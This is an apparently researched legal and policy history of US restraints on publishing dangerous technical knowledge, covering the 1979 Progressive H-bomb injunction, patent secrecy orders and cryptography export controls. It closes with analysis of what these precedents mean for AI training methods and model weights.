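Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because that takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on ideas that would not work. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, and that nobody noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, about twenty-six years after the first American test.

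He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated publishing the technical passages as the modern equivalent of publishing troop movements in wartime.

This is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test, which required the harm to be sure and immediate. Warren himself found that the article "could" help a country build a weapon faster, and any such country would still have needed years to build one. He declared the damage direct and immediate anyway. If a judge may let the size of a catastrophe make up for its low probability, the exception for troop ships becomes much wider and would also cover dangerous work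 in other fields. The Federation of American Scientists, which filed a brief in the case, had already suggested that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same problem.

The Federation urged a settlement, and Warren offered to appoint five mediators (two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair) who would have ten days to agree on what to delete. The magazine refused. Its lawyer told the court that the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper Press, and Warren said he was disappointed. His injunction, with written findings dated 28 March, covered only the Restricted Data in the article. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

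### Others publish, and the government withdraws

A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a government report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library that gave details of thermonuclear weapons. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. The government replied that officials had declassified the report by mistake, and on 15 June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the report in the public domain. The magazine appealed, but its lawyers had waived the right to a quick hearing, so the injunction stayed in force through the summer.

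In April, a group of physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's own affidavits gave away information by confirming that Morland's account was broadly right. The Energy Department classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it in June.

A copy had also reached Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. In late August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, explaining what he had worked out from public sources, and sent copies of the letter to several newspapers. The department declared this letter classified too and obtained a temporary order barring *The Daily Californian* from publishing it. But the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper not covered by the order, published the letter on 16 September.

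The government then moved to drop both cases because there was nothing left for an injunction to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October without a published opinion. Morland's article appeared unaltered in the November issue, about six months late. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the two cases.

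### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government claimed that it could restrain information drawn entirely from the public domain if putting the pieces together created a grave danger. Goodale answered that all invention combines facts that are already public. He argued that under the government's theory, any new idea about atomic weapons would belong to the state as soon as someone had it, and officials could have suppressed a Princeton undergraduate's well-publicised thesis on how to make an atomic bomb.

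Eminent physicists gave sworn statements for both sides. Hans Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950, swore that the concepts in Morland's article did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol of Argonne swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, which accompanied an article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

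*The United States vs. The Progressive*, a selection of affidavits that the magazine printed in May 1979, shows how widely the experts disagreed. According to one government affidavit, the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. According to one defence affidavit, the article's ideas could be worked out in hours. According to another, people who spend their careers with classified papers are poor judges of what an outsider can deduce. That point is fair, but the defence's evidence was also weak in one respect, because five of its physicists could not lawfully read the article they were testifying about. The Justice Department had not cleared three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused clearance on principle.

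Warren sided with Bethe. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which facts mattered and ask the right questions. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example also helps the defence, because a foreign weapons laboratory would employ people much more like Taylor than Morland.

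The best evidence that others could assemble the same facts is that Morland did it with so little training. He also relied on interviews, though, and an employee may have let something classified slip in one. Hansen's often-cited letter is weaker evidence because his design was not as good as Morland's, and he wrote after months of publicity and with the Argonne letter in hand. In the government's favor, Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had managed it.

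Warren found that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in any public source, so the injunction did not depend on the theory that public facts can add up to a secret. The evidence gives that theory some support, though less than the government wanted. A government witness said that earlier publications had mixed correct hints with incorrect ones. Knowing which hints to trust is valuable even if all of them are public, and a writer who sorts them saves readers work. But readers would ordinarily have had no particular reason to believe Morland, a freelance journalist. The lawsuit, which included sworn statements from three cabinet secretaries and a Nobel laureate, gave them a reason to believe his article.

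The feared spread of hydrogen bombs did not follow. Morland notes that twenty-four years later the same five countries were still the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had told him that millions would suffer, later wrote that removing the mystery had probably discouraged talented scientists from weapons work. The unchanged list of acknowledged powers is modest evidence that the article did little harm. It doesn't show that the ideas were worthless to a weapons programme, because, as Warren said, a country also needs the industry and staff to build a bomb.

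### What the case leaves open

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for decisions about classification. It is a weak one, because a trial judge's preliminary ruling may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them, and no appeals court has ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren held, without a full trial, that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad as applied to the magazine, and that publication would "likely" violate it.

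The government would have a harder case for blocking publication of instructions for training a dangerous AI model than it had before Warren. Congress has not made such knowledge secret, so the government would lack a statute like the one Warren called the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers. Warren also said he would have granted the injunction on Stewart's test alone, but he gave that a single sentence and no higher court reviewed it. The government would also have to prove what the instructions added to the published research. In 1979, physicists who had spent their careers on the subject disagreed about what the magazine article added, and Warren declined to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions.

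Courts have also not settled whether technical instructions get the same protection as other writing. Morland's article was a political argument with technical passages, and Warren thought the magazine could make its case without them. Instructions published on their own contain no such argument. On appeal, the government argued that the First Amendment does not protect "technical data" at all. The court dismissed the appeal without ruling on this, and the question arose again in later disputes over source code and model weights.

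## Secrecy orders on private patent applications

The Department of Energy found out about Morland's article because a reader passed on a draft. Patent law brings private inventions to officials' attention more regularly, since anyone who wants an American patent must send the government a description detailed enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies read those descriptions before publication and block their release. It covers every field of technology and applies even to an inventor who worked alone with his own money.

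Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, for wartime only, and revived them in 1940. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Congress extended this power to peacetime in the 1951 Act without settling why peacetime secrecy was justified.

### From application to order

Patent Office examiners with security clearances screen each application against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. Nestor notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that the current lists are classified. The most recent list available to the public dates from 1971 and includes solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare, so inventors can't easily guess which applications examiners will flag.

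Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, if the government has a property interest in an invention, then to obtain a secrecy order the interested agency need only say that publication "might" harm national security. If the government has no such interest, the commissioner of patents shows applications that raise concern to the defence agencies, and one of them must conclude that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The commissioner must then issue the order. His staff can point out that the invention has already been published, but they can't refuse.

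Few patent applications result in secrecy orders. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to government agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under these orders, 200 already carried security markings when they arrived because they came from the government or its contractors.

*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) contains the wording of a standard secrecy order. The order forbade the applicant, his heirs, his lawyers and anyone who had bought the rights to disclose the invention to any person who did not know of it before the order, including their own employees. They had to warn anyone they had already told, unless that person was a foreigner, in which case they had to tell him nothing and report him to the Patent Office. A permit sent with the order let them discuss the invention with federal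 officials and with a minimum number of trusted colleagues working on it for the government. The permit did not mention developing the invention for private customers.

The Federal Register describes three kinds of secrecy order in use today. One is meant to prevent unlawful exports, one requires the application to be handled like any other classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases.

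An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by stating that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without renewal. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979.

An applicant can ask for the order to be lifted and then appeal to the secretary of commerce, though he may not know what he is arguing against. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and the Patent Office rescinded all three orders before the secretary ruled. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Nestor writes that court challenges are still rare.

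The Act also stops inventors from avoiding a secrecy order by filing abroad first. They need a licence to file in another country within six months of filing in the United States, and they can lose the American patent if they file without one. Someone who wilfully discloses an invention under an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can also lose the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention.

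The Act offers compensation for the damage an order does and for any government use of the invention. The inventor can apply once the Patent Office has told him that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If he and the agency can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and he can sue for more. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Defence officials knew of 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders they had requested. They argued that an inventor who could have sold only to the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. The largest settlements the committee described, with International Telephone and Telegraph and with General Electric, were mostly payments for the government's use of radar inventions.

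### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's counts of secrecy orders for each year. The last column covers what officials call "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
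|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356, but none of the increase fell on private inventors. The Navy requested 168 of the orders and the Air Force 113. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders a year from 600,000 applications, which was roughly right for 2020 but far too low for 2024. For fiscal 2025, a speaker in the recording *Your patent sucks* gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. These figures are plausible but second-hand.

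So the typical secrecy order covers an invention that the military already owned or paid for. Only the few orders in the last column matter for private replication, and the public almost never hears about them. Two from 1978 became known because the inventors protested publicly.

### Davida's cipher device

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested the order during a wider dispute with academic cryptographers.

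The order did not explain what the danger was. Davida heard about it over the telephone while several students in the room listened. He told Congress that his department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He now had to name the people who had received the report, which would involve his colleagues, and he worried about having to prove that he had not leaked it.

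A secrecy order forbids disclosure of the invention, but the standard wording doesn't forbid the recipient to complain about the order. The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, and the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and then the *New York Times* reported the story. On 15 June a one-paragraph notice rescinded the order. Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, wrote a letter the following month that evidently concerns Davida's case. It said that the foundation had not used the formal procedure, and it credited the university administration's own contacts.

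Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later told Congress that the order had been a well-meant attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed, and that a mid-level employee had been able to make the decision. The committee did not accept the employee's role as an excuse, because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible. It also thought the Patent Office was wrong to send inventions funded by one agency to other agencies for review. Inman had earlier said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, nobody would have considered a secrecy order.

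### The Seattle voice scrambler

Carl Nicolai and his partners built their Phasorphone in a Seattle garage, working evenings and weekends. Reason's *Data Privacy*, an account openly on the inventors' side, names four of them, while the House committee names three. The device scrambled speech on citizens'-band and marine radio and could be adapted for telephones. It was to sell for about $200, while existing devices that were about as secure cost several thousand dollars. Time magazine reported that the NSA first offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they declined both.

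They applied for a patent in October 1977, and their secrecy order, which also came in April 1978, stopped them from marketing the device. When they asked why, the NSA's general counsel replied that the reasons were classified. For a while the Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible, but their representative later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy.

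The NSA was divided too. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) includes an extract from the agency's internal history. According to the extract, neither the research directorate nor the directorate responsible for protecting communications wanted the invention classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were public. The operations directorate argued for secrecy. Inman sided with it and told Congress that the Act had forced a "quick, snap decision".

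Lawyers' letters over the summer did not help the inventors, nor did a letter from Senator Warren Magnuson to the NSA. In September the inventors took the story to the journal *Science*, the Associated Press picked it up, and Magnuson asked the commerce secretary to give them a hearing. No hearing took place, but the government rescinded the order on 11 October, and the NSA said the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

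Publicity probably determined when the order ended. It had stood through five months of private correspondence, but ended about a month after *Science* printed the story. The NSA's technical case was weak from the start, however, and an order on something truly new might have withstood the same campaign. Inman complained that the inventors had used the order as advertising, since buyers would conclude that a scrambler the NSA wanted to suppress must be good.

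Even a six-month order was expensive. The inventors had spent $33,000 on development, and they spent about $30,000 more on lawyers. Only a few days were left before the deadline for foreign applications, and they could afford to file only in Canada. They received their American patent in February 1980.

Afterwards, the NSA required a board of its most senior staff to agree before it requested another secrecy order. It had also been ending old orders, and by 1980 it had seven left, six of them on cryptographic inventions more than forty years old. According to Patent Office figures, it requested none from 2020 to 2023 and two in 2024.

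### Japan and Britain

Japan had no comparable system until 1 May 2024, when the patent provisions of its 2022 Economic Security Promotion Act took effect. The Japan Patent Office's *System for Non-Disclosure of Patent Applications* (2024) explains that a "security designation" suspends publication and the decision on the patent. The designation applies to inventions whose disclosure would be highly likely to let outsiders endanger the nation and its citizens. *Year one of the Patent Non-Disclosure System in Japan* (Nakajima, 2025) describes two stages of examination, first by the Patent Office and then by the Cabinet Office, and a ban on filing certain inventions abroad. The first stage must finish within three months, according to a guide from the Japanese firm TIMEWELL, and the prime minister makes the designation.

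The Japanese government must also tell applicants before it designates an invention, and they can avoid designation by withdrawing the application. American applicants do not have this choice, and a secrecy order remains in force even if they abandon the application.

In Britain, section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office prohibit or restrict publication of an application that contains information of a kind ministers have listed as sensitive. A minister must reconsider the restriction within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. Violating it is punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers can choose whether to pay inventors for hardship, so British inventors have a weaker legal position than American ones, though perhaps not much weaker in practice. Section 23 also restricts foreign filing, but only for military and other sensitive technology,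 and a resident who has filed in Britain can generally file abroad after six weeks if no restriction has been imposed.

Section 22 also covers information that would endanger "the safety of the public", even if it has no military connection. Of the three laws, it would be the most natural fit for concerns that criminals might misuse an AI method. But in all three countries, the process starts only when someone files a patent application.

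### Secrecy orders and AI methods

There is no public count of secrecy orders on machine-learning inventions because the Patent Office lists orders by agency and type, not by technology. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the system's scope is unknown because the criteria are secret. An order on an AI invention could well exist, most likely on a defence contractor's work.

The easiest way for a frontier developer to protect an invention is not to apply for a patent. A training method runs on the company's own servers, where customers can't reverse-engineer it, so keeping it secret may be worth more to the company than a patent that publishes it. A patent application would not normally include the model's weights. The US Army's Signal Corps also chose not to file in 1937, when it decided that two of its cipher inventions were too important for anyone to seek even secret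 patents on them.

A developer that wants credit more than secrecy can publish before applying for a patent. American law lets an inventor file up to a year after publication, and Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, in force since 2013, weakened secrecy orders by widening the exceptions for such early disclosures. In both of the 1978 cases, the order came about six months after the application. If a developer waited the full year to file and the order took as long, it could come about a year and a half after publication.

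A secrecy order could slow the developer that receives it more than a rival that replicates its work. Suppose a developer files first and receives an order on a new training method. Staff who already know the method can presumably keep using it, but they can't explain it to a new colleague without permission. A rival that discovers the method independently and doesn't file is under no order, so it can use or publish the method.

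Secrecy orders could still matter for inventions that need patents, such as a chip that competitors can buy and dissect, or for a university that earns part of its income from patent licences. But each order that becomes known gives inventors another reason not to apply for patents. Nicolai's group reacted this way and did not apply for a patent on their next product, a pocket-sized encryption unit for home computers introduced in 1979. Instead, they removed the identifying numbers from the components and set the components in epoxy to make the unit expensive to copy. No secrecy order followed, but in January 1980 the State Department wrote that they would need a munitions licence to sell it abroad.

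## Export controls on cryptography, 1977–2000

American law treated encryption as a weapon, so the State Department could demand a munitions licence for Nicolai's home-computer accessory. Its authority came from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which it applied through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Unlike a secrecy order, arms-export law applied to anyone who sent encryption abroad. The first dispute over the law concerned scientific papers. A longer dispute, over software, ended in 2000, when the government gave up most of what it had tried to control.

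### The Meyer letter and the review of papers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. The next year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium with several papers on the new methods. Before it opened, a member named Joseph Meyer warned the institute in a letter that presenting the papers might expose it and the authors to prosecution under the arms-export law. Meyer turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), though he had given only his home address.

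The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. The NSA was unhappy, though. An internal history declassified in 2009 records that it had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, even while it accepted that they had found it without access to secrets.

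The agency worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not read, or would learn from the papers that their existing ciphers were weak. It also feared for American codes, because some of the equipment in use dated from just after the Second World War. Wallerstein noted, however, that American businesses needed good encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could itself damage security.

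The NSA next turned to research grants. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. He argued that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security and suggested that the two researchers talk to the NSA about funding. The foundation paid for Adleman's work anyway, but required him to submit anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to that wording and negotiated different wording.

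Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the NSA wanted the kind of legal control over cryptography that the Department of Energy claimed over atomic energy, and hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend it. The committee considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the field needed. It proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. An author who disliked the agency's comments could ignore them or appeal to a panel of five. George Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, sat on the committee and was the only member to dissent. He thought a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

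By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this arrangement and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The arrangement worked well, but under unusually favourable conditions. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. The NSA still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper would be published without review. This worry was reasonable, because an author who wanted to publish a breakthrough quickly did not have to show it to the government. AI researchers publish far more papers than any agency could review in this way.

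### Encryption on the Munitions List

Courts had meanwhile made it harder to use arms-export law against papers. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read ITAR's rules on "technical data" narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. The State Department adopted that reading in 1984 (Richey 1996, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*).

The Munitions List covered tanks, radar, body armour and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", whether the software was for military or civilian use. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the NSA had used these rules to block exports of antivirus software.

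American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, so the rules mainly hurt those that wanted to sell one product everywhere. The Software Publishers Association, the industry's trade body, expected sales of encryption software to pass $5 billion a year within five years. In July 1992 it reached an agreement with the government under which the State Department would allow exports of mass-market programs that used either of two commercial ciphers, RC2 and RC4, if the keys were short. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, puts the limit at under 40 bits, but in practice companies exported programs with 40-bit keys. Critics told him that short keys would give users a false sense of security.

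The software industry wanted more than this. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls, and supporters attached it to a larger export bill. According to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the House Intelligence Committee removed the measure after the NSA lobbied heavily.

### How long a short key lasted

Each bit of a key is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977, has a 56-bit key with 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion. That is 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as many. If an attacker could try every 40-bit key in one hour, the same machines would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. On average, the attacker would find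 the right key after trying half of them.

Between 1995 and 1998 researchers and volunteers showed in public what such searches took.

| Date | Key length | Who searched, and with what | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher, with about 120 workstations and two parallel computers | 8 days | About $10,000 of computing, by Netscape's estimate |
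| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | Idle university machines |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project, with tens of thousands of computers | 96 days | Donated computer time |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | distributed.net, another volunteer project | About 40 days | Donated computer time |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, with a purpose-built machine | 56 hours | Under $250,000 |

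Doligez attacked the export version of Netscape's web browser, which people were starting to use for credit-card payments. Netscape said that $10,000 was a lot to spend on reading one message. Seventeen months later, Goldberg broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. At that rate, his machines would have taken about 26 years to break a 56-bit key (3.5 hours multiplied by 65,536). The foundation's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

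By 1997 a determined student could break the encryption that American companies sold abroad. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, and the NSA had little reason to agree to a key-length limit that would keep it out. But a limit that let the NSA decrypt messages also let others do so. Longer keys would have stopped the student, because there are 2⁷² times as many possible 128-bit keys as 56-bit keys, and nobody could build enough machines to search them all.

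### PGP, and a book that could leave the country

The controls worked best against companies that had business to lose, but Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave his software away. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail and files, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors in California spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason, so no court decided whether putting a program on an American site that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. The investigation was hard on Zimmermann, but it had no effect on the copies already abroad, and the publicity probably brought PGP more users.

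In February 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn tested the rules by asking the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, whose last part prints the source code of several ciphers. (Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, which a computer has to translate into object code before running it.) The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, which the department classed as a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost, and sued in September 1995.

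Richey, the trial judge in Washington, ruled against Karn in March 1996 and made it fairly clear that he thought the case a waste of time. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List. He assumed without deciding that source code is protected speech, but upheld the rule because the government was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it. Such a rule only has to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary, a standard the Supreme Court had set in a case about burning draft cards.

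Karn argued that foreigners could already get the same ciphers on the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he would not examine. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because Karn admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort.

Copying source code from a book took more work than copying a file, but only the first person to copy it had to do that work. In 1997 PGP's publisher legally exported the source code of a new version as a set of printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and put the working program online for everyone else.

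### The 1996 transfer to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list, where it received the codes 5A002 for equipment and 5D002 for software. The new rules took effect on 30 December. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the authorities obtain a user's key.

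In other ways Commerce treated encryption more strictly than almost anything else on its list. Clinton's order denied encryption the usual exemption for published software and the usual easing of controls when comparable goods were available abroad. The new rules also counted posting an encryption program on the internet as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it, though they left printed source code uncontrolled.

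The US government's later brief against Karn, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Second Motion*, defended these controls. It cited the finding in the president's order that encryption software needs control because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information in it. Source code got no special treatment, since anyone can turn it into a working program in seconds. Officials had evidently written the order with the free-speech lawsuits in mind. The order also showed that the exemption for published software was a policy choice, and that a president could withdraw it for a single technology.

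The transfer put the rules under IEEPA, an emergency-powers law. Unlike the arms-export law, IEEPA doesn't forbid courts to review what the government puts on its list, a consequence officials can't have wanted. In January 1997 an appeals court did not rule on the constitutional question in Karn's case and sent it back to be heard again. According to Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case* (1999), a new judge agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence.

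### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed a cipher called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his paper on it, the source code, or a set of plain-English instructions. The department said he needed one for all three. He sued in February 1995, and a few months later the department decided that the paper had never needed a licence.

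Bernstein won in the trial court, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. Fletcher (1999) wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the rule against prior restraint. The government had argued that code is different because it can control a machine. Fletcher replied that expression doesn't lose protection because it has some practical function, since otherwise the government could censor speech once computers responded to spoken commands.

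Protected speech can still be subject to licensing if the procedure is fair, and Fletcher found that this one was not. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with" national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could suspend the deadline indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher's test differed from the one in the Pentagon Papers case, which required certain and immediate harm. Her ruling left open the possibility that a licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and court review would be upheld.

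Fletcher called the holding narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. Snuffle was also an easy case because Bernstein had left out a component that it needed to run. The program filled less than four printed pages, and he meant it partly as a political argument, to show that the government controlled ciphers but not the freely available functions from which anyone could make one.

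The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was more like conduct than speech, since most people who download a cipher want to use it rather than read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Nelson's view seems to better describe how most people use encryption software, but it does little to help a scientist who has to ask permission first. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's point and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

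The government asked for a rehearing of *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger panel, and the Ninth Circuit agreed on 30 September 1999 (Hug 1999). The order also withdrew Fletcher's opinion, the most famous ruling that code is speech, so the opinion stopped being a precedent less than five months after she wrote it. The government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to the trial judge.

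Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. It also said he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper without a licence, but not electronically if it contained the same code. The trial court ruled that source code was too functional and not expressive enough to deserve First Amendment protection.

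In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling. Martin (2000) held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. His holding is broader than Fletcher's because it isn't limited to cryptography, and no court has withdrawn it.

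Martin's ruling in Junger's case left the export rules in place. He wrote that courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Martin found that the evidence did not settle this, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider under the new regulations.

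The courts never settled whether the controls were lawful. One trial judge assumed that source code was speech and upheld them. One appeals court struck them down in an opinion it then withdrew, and another held that source code was speech without deciding whether the controls were lawful. None of the three rulings decided whether object code, which people don't normally read, is speech. They therefore offer little precedent for deciding whether model weights, which are harder to read than any source code, count as speech.

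### The rules of January 2000

The government had been loosening the commercial controls for some time. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes an earlier change that allowed companies to export 56-bit products to almost all destinations after a single technical review, without having to promise key recovery. This change came at the end of 1998, a few months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken a 56-bit key in less than three days.

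In September 1999 the White House announced a much larger change, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could now export encryption with keys of any length to any non-government customer outside the embargoed countries, once it had submitted the product for review and waited 30 days. It could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Anyone who notified the Commerce Department could post publicly available source code online without checking who downloaded it. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) further eased exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Poland.

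Karn let his case lapse. He wrote on his web page, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, that winning in court would have been more satisfying but that he had got practically everything he wanted. Bernstein continued his case because he thought the new rules still burdened researchers. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), the judge relied on those assurances and dismissed the case without ruling on the rules. A case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016), attributes the dismissal to Bernstein's lack of standing to sue.

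The government gave up limiting the strength of exported encryption, but encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. Exporters must submit some products for review or file reports on them, and they need a licence to supply certain powerful network equipment and code-breaking tools to foreign governments. Exports to sanctioned countries remain largely prohibited. Since 2021, people who publish source code that uses standard ciphers haven't had to notify anyone.

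### Why the government gave way

Commercial demand explains most of the government's retreat from the controls. The government relaxed them in 1992, 1996 and 1998, each time giving software companies part of what they had asked for, before any appeals court had ruled against the controls. The industry lost in Congress in 1993, when few people bought anything online. By 1999 shops and banks depended on encryption, and more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill that would have removed most of the controls. The administration announced its new policy before the House could vote on the bill.

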